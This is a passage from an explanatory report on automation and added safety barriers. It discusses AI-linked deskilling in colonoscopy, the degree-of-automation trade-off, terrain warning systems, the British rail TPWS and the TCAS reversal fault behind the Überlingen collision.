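| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall is large (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex. If the fall is real and lasting, it matters for patients, because doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancer. It would also mean that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI, because they compared AI with doctors whose unaided work it had already made worse.

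However, there are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost a skill. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or more hurried doctors could have lowered the detection rate. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. The detection rate was also lower than before on days when the AI was on, even though the tool normally raises it. That difference could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if luck had contributed to those high rates. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

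The timing also fits poorly with deskilling. These doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, and it would be surprising if decades of experience faded within a few months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That is closer to complacency that carries over to examinations without AI, and extra practice might not fix it.

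In a letter of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer the more hopeful explanation that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a reply, three members of the original team described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That seems right, since the study is a good reason to run such a trial but a weak basis for telling hospitals that AI has already deskilled their doctors.

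Automation can also hide a weakness the operator already had. Strauch describes an airline captain who had failed two flight examinations because of trouble with instrument landing approaches, then passed each on the second attempt. On his new aircraft he let the autopilot fly the approach and controlled only the speed himself. This worked for months in clear weather, and anyone who checked only how accurately the autopilot flew the approaches would have thought him competent. In January 1994, in cloud and light snow near Columbus, Ohio, he let the speed drop too far and the aircraft crashed.

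### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation has these effects, a designer could have the machine do less. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, one machine might flag abnormal symptoms, another suggest a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment and a fourth deliver the drug. A machine has a higher *degree of automation* when it covers more of these stages and leaves less to people at each one.

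Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, argue that a higher degree of automation helps more while the machine works and does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. Their claim rests on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the conditions in each experiment once by degree of automation and once by how well people did. The table gives the average agreement between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

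| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The harm was greatest when the machine chose actions for people as well as informing them. Among experiments with this kind of automation, the rank correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure seems to come from only two experiments, because the others in the group did not measure such performance. Rankings also give only the direction of an effect, so a plant manager could not use any of these figures to estimate how much worse the staff would do.

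Most of the experiments used students, and the main dispute is over whether their results hold for experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures were not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning in turn argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect laboratory results to predict what happens in them.

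Experts may well keep track of an automated process in ways that students can't, or the simulator study may have been too insensitive to detect the effect. So far, the trade-off is fairly well supported for beginners doing simple tasks but unproven for the people who run real plants. Reducing automation in an existing plant would therefore probably make routine work worse and might not make failures less harmful.

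### What has improved, and what people add

Strauch thinks that the problems Bainbridge described are still unresolved and will remain so as long as nobody can guarantee a faultless machine. He also reports that flying has become much safer. In the early 1980s the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote in 2017, its last fatal jet airliner crash had been at San Francisco in 2013. He suggests several causes, including better training, systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain and aircraft, and flight recorders that let airlines discover, for example, that their crews descend too fast at a particular airport. So people can greatly reduce the harm without solving the underlying problem.

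The three autothrottle accidents Strauch discusses are less encouraging. Airlines and regulators read accident reports closely, yet crews lost track of their speed in 1984, 2009 and 2013. Strauch partly blames the economics of training, which costs a company money and earns it none, so the company has little reason to do more than the regulator requires. The airline that flew the 777 discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally, although Bainbridge had recommended this kind of manual practice thirty years earlier.

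Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating the person as the weak part of the system, as the discussion so far has done. Their objection is in keeping with Hollnagel's Safety-II, which values the adjustments people make. When hospitals introduced new patient monitors for heart surgery, the standard display made it hard to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff devised a long set-up routine that they repeated before every operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that variability in how people work is an "indispensable asset", and that designers who try to suppress it end up needing more of it.

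Hollnagel and Dekker are right that people have to adjust, but the second mate on the cruise ship was adjusting too. The hospital staff differed from him mostly because they understood what their equipment was doing and had time to prepare. Hollnagel and Dekker's other main example fits Leveson's point that flexible people still need accurate information. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down, and Boeing had not told pilots about it. A retrofit that shows people what the machine is doing makes their flexibility more useful, while one that only adds stricter procedures may remove flexibility that the system needs.

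Training with staged failures is one way to prepare people. Some experiments have found that experiencing a failure during training changes how people later work with automation, although none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people this way. But simulator exercises can become predictable, as they had for the controllers of an oil pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010. For 17 hours the controllers attributed the alarms to a harmless gap in the flow, and they restarted the pumps twice, which forced more oil out through the break. Bainbridge had already recognized that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted trainers to teach general ways of diagnosing problems and to use faults that trainees don't expect.

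### What a retrofit has to change

The four mechanisms call for different repairs:

- Falling vigilance: people should not have to notice rare events by watching for them. An alarm with a sound is the usual answer, or in a car a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. Making the machine fail more often to keep people alert is a bad idea, because, as Bainbridge warned, they will stop trusting it.
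- Complacency and automation bias: the machine should fail obviously, and should show how hard it is working to keep things normal. Slides hosted by NASA likewise recommend transparency as a way to reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail.
- Mode confusion: the machine should announce a change of mode in a way that a busy person can't miss. Its maker must also tell users that the mode exists, and removing modes that nobody needs would be better still.
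- Deskilling: people need regular work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, with simulators where that is impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues propose periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

These repairs can interfere with each other. Adding a sound for every mode change adds to the alarms that tired staff already ignore, and a good alarm gives people another reason not to check for themselves.

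Practising without the machine may also harm someone other than the person practising. In the Polish data, doctors found an adenoma in about three more patients in every hundred when the AI was on than when it was off. A hospital that switches the AI off to keep its doctors in practice should expect them to miss some growths that it would have marked. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI will be unavailable or wrong, and on whether a simulator could provide the same practice without putting patients at risk.

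## Adding warnings and automatic brakes to equipment in service

When people can't reliably catch a dangerous mistake themselves, their organisation can add a barrier that catches it for them. Some barriers warn a person, who then has to act, and others act automatically. Aviation regulators made airlines fit a device that warns pilots who are about to fly into the ground, while Britain's railways fitted equipment that brakes a train at a red signal. Both retrofits probably saved many lives, although the number is hard to estimate, and both still depended on what people did after the device had worked.

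### Warning pilots about the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a perfectly sound aircraft into a mountain, the sea or the ground short of a runway without realising that it is there. The industry calls this *controlled flight into terrain*. In 1974 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, required airlines to fit a ground proximity warning system to large turbine-powered aircraft. The system uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1992) lists five situations in which it sounds a warning:

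- the aircraft is descending too fast
- the gap between the aircraft and the ground is closing too fast
- the aircraft loses height just after take-off
- the aircraft is near the ground but the crew have not set it up for landing
- the aircraft has dropped below the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway.

The FAA at first left out turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, because it believed their performance made such crashes less likely. A later government study of 25 crashes of smaller turbine aircraft between 1978 and 1987 concluded that the system might have prevented 16 of them. In 1992, 18 years after the first rule, the FAA extended the requirement to turbine aircraft with ten or more seats and gave their operators two years to comply. One airline had asked for four years and the pilots' union for one.

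The early system can't detect a steep slope ahead. IATA's *CFIT* (2016), a study by the airlines' trade association, describes a turboprop that hit a wooded ridge in cloud in May 2005, killing all 15 people on board. According to a simulation by the manufacturer, the pilots should have heard a one-second alert about 25 seconds before impact, and then a continuous order to pull up only in the last five seconds, which was too late to climb away.

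A newer system, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the world's terrain, so it can warn of a ridge ahead. It can also show the surrounding terrain in colour on a cockpit display. American interest in it grew after a Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The FAA commissioned two studies of past crashes, which found that the system could have prevented 95% to 100% of them.

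In March 2000 the FAA made the system compulsory for turbine aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats. Those built after March 2002 had to come with it, and operators had until March 2005 to fit it to older ones. The United Nations' aviation agency set a worldwide deadline of January 2007, mainly for larger turbine aircraft.

### How far crashes fell

Fourteen months after the American deadline, Potter (2006) of the FAA reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that no American-registered aeroplane with the new system had ever flown into terrain. By then, at least 95% of the people carried by American airlines flew in equipped aircraft. Potter described this as a safety benefit of "95% plus", but the figure does not measure a fall in crashes.

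A record of no crashes is encouraging, but its strength as evidence depends on how many crashes the equipped aircraft would have been expected to have without the system. The chance of seeing none by luck is about 5% if three were expected and about 37% if one was. Potter gives neither an expected number nor a count of crashes among aircraft without the system over the same period.

Aircraft equipped with the system have crashed since. In April 2013 one hit the sea close to a runway without triggering an alert. Designers have to make the system less sensitive near runways, because otherwise it would sound at every landing. This leaves crews with less protection during approach and landing, when 43 of the 67 crashes into terrain that IATA counted between 2005 and 2014 occurred.

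NBAA (2026), a trade body for business aviation, made a much larger claim in March 2026, crediting terrain warnings with a 98% fall in airline crashes of this type over the past two decades. It gave no source for the figure. The accident data it cited, from the Flight Safety Foundation, cover 38 crashes of jets and turboprops between 2017 and 2025, which killed 114 people. They include no earlier period for comparison, so the 98% figure can't be calculated from them.

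The dates are also a problem. Two decades before 2026 is 2006, when the deadline for American operators had already passed, so the years since then can't be used to compare American airlines before and after the retrofit.

The 98% figure could still be roughly right for airlines worldwide. IATA's 67 crashes come to about seven a year, and a 98% fall from that rate would leave one every seven or eight years. There was only one in 2015, so the trend was downward. But pilots also gained satellite-guided approaches to difficult runways over this period, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the warnings without separating the two effects. IATA also says that crashes fell significantly after the original 1974 requirement, but it gives no yearly figures for before and after.

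### When pilots do not respond

A terrain warning prevents a crash only if the pilots climb in time. IATA examined nine of the 67 crashes in detail and found no sign that the warning equipment had malfunctioned in any of them. In some cases the crew had enough time but reacted late or did not climb hard enough. IATA also found that the pilots had applied their procedures poorly in all eight crashes where it could assess the crew. It chose the nine crashes because they had sufficiently detailed reports in English, so we can't use them to estimate how often crews in general fail to respond. A study of crashes also leaves out every crew that heard the warning, climbed and landed safely.

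One of the nine was a cargo flight that came down short of the runway in August 2013, killing both pilots. They had not set up the flight computer correctly for the approach, so its guidance was meaningless, and the captain then switched to another descent method without telling the first officer. At about 250 feet above the ground, an alert sounded because they were sinking too fast. They were descending at 1,500 feet a minute, a rate that would bring them to the ground in ten seconds. The captain began to slow the descent, and both pilots saw the runway, but the aircraft hit trees about a mile short of it. The alert for being too low came after the first impact.

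Newer software, which the aircraft did not have, would have given that alert earlier. Investigators could not say whether the pilots would have reacted strongly enough to an earlier alert. The crash is therefore hard to classify as a failure of the device or of the crew, since a slight improvement in either might have prevented it.

Too many warnings also make pilots less likely to respond. In mountainous country, a crew flying safely in clear weather can set off the warnings repeatedly. The captain in one of the crashes may have heard warnings when he previously flew the same approach in good visibility, and other pilots said they always set them off there. A pilot who has learned to disregard the warning on an approach will find it hard to respond to it in cloud. In 1992, companies told the FAA that false warnings taught crews to ignore the system or switch it off. The FAA answered that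 a technical standard revised in the 1970s had already resolved the problem.

Richard Meikle, who leads NBAA's working group on these crashes, said in 2026 that response rates in the data his group had reviewed were "generally quite poor", day and night, over both flat and mountainous ground. He suggested that some pilots think they have more time than they do, while others don't believe the warning. The group published no rates, but it has begun a survey on why pilots hesitate.

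### Stopping trains at red signals

Britain's railways already had the Automatic Warning System, which since the 1950s had sounded a horn in the cab as a train approached a yellow or red signal. If the driver didn't press a button within about two seconds, the brakes came on. But if the driver pressed the button and then failed to slow down, the system did not apply the brakes.

The obvious remedy was automatic train protection, which monitors a train's speed continuously and brakes it if the driver goes too fast or too far. In 1994 British Rail, at the government's prompting and with the railway inspectorate's agreement, decided not to fit it across the existing network. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), the company that took over the track then looked for a cheaper system. It developed TPWS and began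 trials in 1997.

TPWS uses pairs of transmitter loops that lie between the rails and switch on when the signal is red. One pair is at the signal and triggers the emergency brakes of any train that passes over it, whatever the train's speed.

The other pair is usually 15 to 450 metres before the signal and detects trains going too fast to stop there. The first loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. For example, if the timer runs for one second and the loops are 20 metres apart, any train going faster than 20 metres a second, or about 45 miles an hour, will trigger the brakes. Engineers can set a different speed limit at each signal by changing the distance between the loops, without altering the trains.

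On 5 October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with another, killing 31 people. Regulations made that year required a train protection system, and after the collision the industry sped up its programme to install one. It had expected to fit the system to about 20% of signals, chosen by risk. When it finished in 2003, it had fitted about 13,000 signals, or 42%, including those that protect junctions. It had also added loops before buffer stops and some sharp speed restrictions. The programme cost about £560 million.

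The extra signals may not have added much safety. A 1997 study had concluded that fitting 15% to 18% of signals would remove 90% of the risk. Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen, who assessed the matter after Ladbroke Grove, would also have preferred to choose signals by risk instead of fitting every junction.

The spending also looks high against the forecasts of the time. Under a projection published in 2000, 63 people would die between 2000 and 2029 in accidents that an ideal system would prevent. Sir David Davies, an engineer who reviewed the options for the government, expected TPWS to avoid about 70% of the accidents that full protection could prevent, or about 44 deaths. That comes to nearly £13 million for each death avoided, before counting injuries and damage, while in 2015 the industry valued preventing a death at £1.8 million. The Ladbroke Grove crash explains spending on that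 scale much better than cost-benefit analysis alone.

TPWS also has important gaps. It checks a train's speed only at fixed points, so a driver can pass the approach loops slowly and then accelerate. Its designers assumed that trains can brake at 12% of gravity. A train that can do so is sure to stop before the danger point only if it approaches at less than about 75 miles an hour, and many trains on the fastest lines brake less sharply. Uff and Cullen therefore worried that TPWS would work least well where the risk was greatest. At about 100 signals, engineers added another pair of loops further back, which extends protection to roughly 100 miles an hour.

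### Reset and continue

Once TPWS has stopped a train, the driver should find out why and speak to the signaller before moving. Some drivers instead cancelled the brake and drove on, past a red signal and towards whatever it was protecting. The industry calls this *reset and continue*.

The cab's design made this mistake easy. The same light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, the train had approached one too fast, or the driver had been slow to silence the old warning horn. There was no audible warning that he had passed a red signal, and he could miss the light because its position varied between types of train. If he pressed the reset button, the brakes released after a minute. He could also release them by switching the driving desk off and on. A driver who thought he had been slow with the horn could therefore set off believing that nothing was wrong. The same kind of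 mode confusion misled the pilots at San Francisco, but here it came after the automation had worked as intended.

Unnecessary braking probably made drivers take automatic stops less seriously. In 2004 and 2005, TPWS braked trains at speed restrictions about 59 times a month, often when the driver felt in full control. Drivers also had a reason not to report a stop, because doing so meant an investigation and possible discipline.

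By the end of 2014, TPWS had intervened 929 times to stop a train that had passed a red signal, without any action by the driver. In 41 of those cases (4.4%), the driver reset the system and continued. The equipment itself failed far less often, not operating as it should have on five of 1,770 occasions (about 0.3%) between 2002 and early 2013.

The first training had been mostly theory, because few companies had simulators. When one company later tested drivers on TPWS failures and stops in a simulator, some did not realise what had braked the train, and others restarted the desk or switched TPWS off. When the signaller asked drivers whether they had isolated TPWS, they often replied that they would go and do it now. They knew the rules in theory but did not recognise when to apply them.

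The industry made several changes:

- Display: a new panel has three separate lights and speaks a warning when the train passes a red signal or is going too fast. Drivers can't clear the brake by restarting the desk.
- Training: instructors received a set of realistic scenarios for drivers and signallers to work through, together where possible.
- Monitoring: one company began reading every brake application from the train's data recorder, and unreported ones fell almost to zero.
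- Nuisance stops: engineers adjusted the loops at buffer stops, and drivers learned which speed restrictions caught them out. Stops at speed restrictions had fallen to about 36 a month by 2014.

The panel became compulsory only on new trains. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, a working group led by the train operators' association found that fitting it to existing trains would cost too much for the benefit. Each company then decided whether to fit it, so the drivers most used to the old display were likely to keep it.

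Drivers had reset and continued 30 times by the end of 2008, and did so 11 more times in the next six years. If TPWS stopped trains at its average rate over that period, the share of drivers who reset and continued fell from about 6% to about 2.5%. That would be a real improvement, but the numbers are small and several of these changes overlapped.

### Separating TPWS from everything else

*Signals passed at danger*, from the rail regulator ORR, reports that the risk from passed signals fell by around 80% between March 2001 and September 2006. It attributes the fall to TPWS, the withdrawal of old "Mark 1" carriages and a better understanding of why drivers pass signals. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), from the industry's safety body RSSB, states that TPWS alone cut the combined risk from passed signals, speeding and buffer-stop collisions by 60%, but does not explain how this figure was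 calculated or what period it covers.

The three changes work at different points. The campaign against passed signals reduces how often drivers pass signals at danger. TPWS mostly stops the train after the driver has passed one. Newer carriages protect the passengers if trains still collide.

The number of passed signals is therefore a rough guide to the first effect. It peaked at 881 in 1989, fell to 674 by 1999, before the main fitting of TPWS began, and reached 277 in 2009. TPWS may have contributed to the later fall, because the approach loops stop some trains short of the signal and drivers brake earlier to avoid triggering them. But the fall began about ten years before the main fitting, so TPWS can't explain all of it.

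The industry scores each passed signal partly by how bad a collision would have been, given the type of train. So withdrawing Mark 1 carriages also lowers the score, even if the same drivers pass the same signals at the same speeds.

Each change acts on the risk left by the others, so we multiply the fractions of risk they leave rather than add their percentage reductions. If TPWS removed 60% of the risk, the other two changes together removed half of the remaining 40%. If TPWS removed 40%, they removed two thirds of the remaining 60%. Both combinations produce an 80% fall, so we can't work out which is right from the overall fall alone.

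The 929 stops are better evidence because TPWS is known to have acted in each one. Even without it, most of these incidents would have ended harmlessly. Between 1985 and 1992, only about 1% of passed red signals led to injury or death, and at that rate the 929 would have led to about nine such accidents. The true figure is probably higher, because the drivers had taken no action and the signals mostly protect junctions. A more convincing estimate would compare what happened after drivers passed red signals at junctions with and without TPWS during the years when it was being fitted.

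### A simple model of a barrier

A simple model can show why two barriers with similar aims need different improvements:

remaining risk = 1 − (share of risk covered × probability that the barrier works)

The first number in the brackets is the share of the original risk that the barrier would prevent if it worked every time. The second is how often it works, counting any action the pilot or driver must take. For TPWS, the first number is Davies's 70%, which is a share of the accidents that full protection could prevent, and the second comes from the industry's own risk model, which assumes that TPWS fails 2% of the time. For terrain warnings, the first number is the low end of the 95% to 100% range from the FAA's studies, and the response rates are invented.

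| Barrier | Share covered | Probability it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPWS, with the industry's assumption | 0.70 | 0.98 | 31% |
| TPWS, with resets at their recorded rate | 0.70 | 0.95 | 34% |
| TPWS, if it never failed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Terrain warning, if 8 crews in 10 respond properly | 0.95 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Terrain warning, if 6 crews in 10 do | 0.95 | 0.60 | 43% |

Making TPWS perfectly reliable would barely help, because most of the remaining risk comes from fast trains and other cases it does not cover. Eliminating reset and continue would lower the remaining risk by only three or four percentage points, which makes the decision about existing trains easier to understand. Terrain warnings already cover nearly everything, so the main way to reduce the risk in aviation is to get pilots to respond to them. This is presumably why NBAA is asking pilots about their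 reactions.

This crude model treats all covered risk alike, although a barrier may fail more often in the worst conditions, and it leaves out any new risk the barrier creates. It could also count some failures twice, because an estimate of coverage such as Davies's may already allow for them. The model is useful for deciding what to measure next, but not for predicting the number of deaths.

### How a stopgap became permanent

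The railway intended TPWS as a quick, cheap stopgap. In 2001 Uff and Cullen expected a European system with continuous speed supervision to replace it within ten years, but by 2015 the Train Protection Strategy Group was planning to keep it for another 25 to 35 years. RSSB now describes a 30-year move to the European Train Control System. The industry does not yet have all the money for this move, and some lines may never get the new system.

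Part of the delay comes from how long signalling lasts. Railways usually replace it after 30 to 40 years, so a line that gets new signals with the old kind of protection may keep both for that long.

The success of TPWS also weakened the case for replacing it. The group estimated in 2015 that the accidents TPWS could influence still caused harm equivalent to 0.66 deaths a year, counting injuries as fractions of a death. On the industry's usual values, removing all of that risk over 25 years would justify spending at most about £40 million, less than a tenth of what TPWS had cost. The case for the European system therefore rests largely on other benefits, such as running more trains on the same track. This mild form of lock-in is to be expected with any cheap partial barrier, because removing the risk that is easiest to remove also removes much of the argument for paying to remove the rest.

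## How faults in an added safeguard are found and repaired

A safeguard that stays in service for decades, as terrain warnings and TPWS have, can have faults. Someone has to find them while people are relying on the device, and then get every operator to install the correction. TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft and instructs them how to avoid it, was repaired this way between 2000 and 2015. Engineers had already developed a correction when two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002, killing 71 people.

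### How TCAS II works

The United States made TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) compulsory on larger airliners at the end of 1993, after a series of accidents and near misses. European states followed in 2000. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the 2002 collision, explains the system in detail.

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that automatically answers queries from other radios. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, finds its direction with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest together.

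At cruising height, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, so that the pilots can look for each other. If about 35 seconds remain and the aircraft are still going to pass too close, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilot should switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

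TCAS works independently of air traffic control, so it can still help when an air traffic controller has made a mistake. But this meant that a person on the ground and a computer on board, both controllers in Leveson's sense, could now command the same aircraft's altitude. The person on the ground received no automatic report of the computer's advisories and depended on a busy pilot to mention them by radio.

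### The collision near Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near the German town of Überlingen. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace.

Only one controller was working, because his colleague had gone to rest, as night staff had done for years with their managers' knowledge. He was covering two workstations and handling a delayed Airbus landing at another airport. Technicians' work on the computers had removed the visual collision warning from his screen, and they had also switched off the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

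| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | Flying level |
| 36 | The crew begin to descend, and TCAS announces "climb, climb" | TCAS announces "descend, descend", and the captain complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | Descending |
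| 22 | Descending | TCAS announces "increase descent", and the captain descends faster |
| 13 | Descending | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb", but the crew continue down | Descending |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then made matters worse by telling the crew that the Boeing was ahead and to their right, when it was to their left.

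According to an analysis by EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation safety organisation, the original advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The Tupolev crew did not take into account that the other crew had very probably just received the opposite instruction. A controller may have information that TCAS lacks, but his instruction is not coordinated with the advisory the other crew receives from its own TCAS. This is the main reason for a pilot to follow TCAS over a controller.

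### Two instructions and no clear rule

The rules available to the Tupolev crew did not clearly set out that reasoning. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, described TCAS as something to "assist" pilots, left them free to use their "best judgement", and did not address advisories that contradicted a controller. The manufacturer called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but also described following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. A Russian right-of-way rule also required a pilot who noticed an aircraft on the left at the same height to descend, although the instructor cited the controller as the reason for descending.

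In October 1998, the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had published a training leaflet that correctly advised pilots to follow TCAS if its advisory conflicted with a controller's instruction. The leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft because neither came from a member state. The Boeing's crew had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, but the Tupolev's crew had trained only in the classroom and on a parked aircraft because their simulators had no TCAS.

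The BFU listed the crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as an immediate cause of the accident and the poor integration of TCAS into aviation as a systemic one. The systemic cause is more useful to designers of retrofits. Regulators had added a second source of commands without clearly establishing whether pilots should follow it or air traffic control when the two conflicted, which left crews about half a minute to decide.

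### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

The version of TCAS on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse its advisories if a pilot did the opposite of what was advised. Here, it could have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. A reversal required several conditions, including that the aircraft to be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The designers had set these conditions to prevent repeated reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Because both aircraft descended at similar rates, they stayed too close in height for a reversal.

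The software also calculated as if its own aircraft's pilot would obey its instructions. The Tupolev's computer kept evaluating its "climb" instruction by where the aircraft would be if it climbed, even while the aircraft was descending. In STAMP terms, its process model was wrong, as was the Moerdijk operators' model of their reactor, but here the designers had built in the error.

EUROCONTROL later simulated the collision using the correction to TCAS that engineers had developed before the accident. The corrected TCAS would have issued a reversal, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

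### Finding the fault in service

Analysts at EUROCONTROL had predicted trouble with the reversal software, which reached its final form in version 7.0 in 2000. According to Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, a 2006 conference paper, this prediction led to monitoring in Europe from 2001 to 2005. A near-collision over Japan in 2001 also involved the fault. By 2006, analysts knew of twelve events: eight in Europe, one in Japan and three in the United States. (An article in Flight International counts eight in Europe besides Überlingen, so the totals may differ by one.)

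The European team combined data from aircraft recorders and radar with reports from pilots and controllers. Analysts found most of the twelve events through monitoring programmes, and they found such events wherever they ran a programme. Without this monitoring, the Japanese near-collision and the Überlingen collision could have looked like two unrelated cases of pilots disobeying an instruction.

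To estimate how often the fault occurred, the team used one large airline that had two such events in 14 months, while flying about 30,000 hours a month:

- Two events in roughly 423,000 flight hours is 4.7 per million hours.
- European airlines flew about 12.5 million hours a year, which gives about 59 events a year.
- The team put the chance that an event ends in a collision at 0.46%, which gives one collision about every four years.

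This was well above the rate that regulators accept for catastrophic events, but the estimate rested on only two events. The 95% confidence interval for the event rate runs from 0.57 to 17 per million hours. With the same 0.46%, that range implies from about one collision every thirty years to one a year. Even the low end implies about seven events a year in Europe, but analysts found only eight in around five years, so monitoring probably missed most of them.

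Recorders and radar show what an aircraft did, but investigators usually have to ask the pilots why. People who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet, as did the train drivers who did not report TPWS stops. Under German law, the sole purpose of BFU's investigation was to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The Zurich controller gave four interviews and answered every question, and BFU called his statements an essential basis for its analysis. In its October 2001 safety policy, however, his employer had said only that it might adopt a confidential, non-punitive reporting scheme.

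Recording an incident doesn't help much if the organisation corrects the wrong thing. In May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while working alone. Swiss investigators partly blamed the lack of a second controller. The company held a 30-minute discussion with him, kept no record of it, and added a scale for judging distances to its radar screens. Fourteen months later he was alone again, and the maintenance work had removed the scale. After the collision, BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times.

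### The two changes

Engineers proposed two main changes, which became part of version 7.1.

With the new reversal logic, TCAS checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If it isn't, TCAS bases its predictions on what the aircraft is actually doing. The change also relaxes the 100-foot condition, so TCAS can reverse its advisory when two aircraft descend or climb together.

The other change replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old instruction always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but the wording did not make this clear. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a training presentation for pilots, refers to numerous cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead, and says that only chance prevented accidents. More training might have reduced these mistakes, but the new wording removed the ambiguity even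 for pilots who had forgotten their training.

### Testing the correction before installing it

Engineers compared the old and new versions of the software by running both on the same simulated encounters. Collisions are too rare for an airline to learn whether the new version works by installing it on a few aircraft.

*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) reports the largest of these tests. The FAA simulated about 8.4 million encounters between two aircraft, many of them timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. Chludzinski, who analysed the results at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically at their closest point.

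| Encounter | Near-collisions that version 7.1 prevented | New near-collisions with version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, and one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, and both pilots obey it | 0 | 23 |

The correction therefore made things slightly worse for crews who did everything right. Most of the 23 new near-collisions began with an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet a minute, and 21 involved an equipment combination that Chludzinski expected to be rare. She considered these near-collisions undesirable but not alarming, which seems reasonable given the other two rows. These encounters were deliberately extreme, so the ratio of 648 to 40 doesn't predict how many real collisions the new version would prevent.

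An early version of the new reversal logic included a component meant to prevent harmful reversals that engineers had seen only in simulations. Lincoln Laboratory found in simulations that this component made TCAS perform worse when the pilots of both aircraft followed its instructions. The designers removed the component so that it would not delay the rest of the correction. Without this testing, airlines might have installed it and discovered the problem in flight.

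### Changing the rule and changing the equipment

The rule on whom pilots should obey needed no new equipment. On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS regardless of any contrary instruction from a controller. BFU had to address the subject again in May 2004, when it asked ICAO to make its rules uniform, clear and unambiguous. In its 2012 presentation, EUROCONTROL told pilots always to follow an advisory, even against a controller's instruction, and said they were already required to do so. The rule therefore applied before any airline had to install version 7.1.

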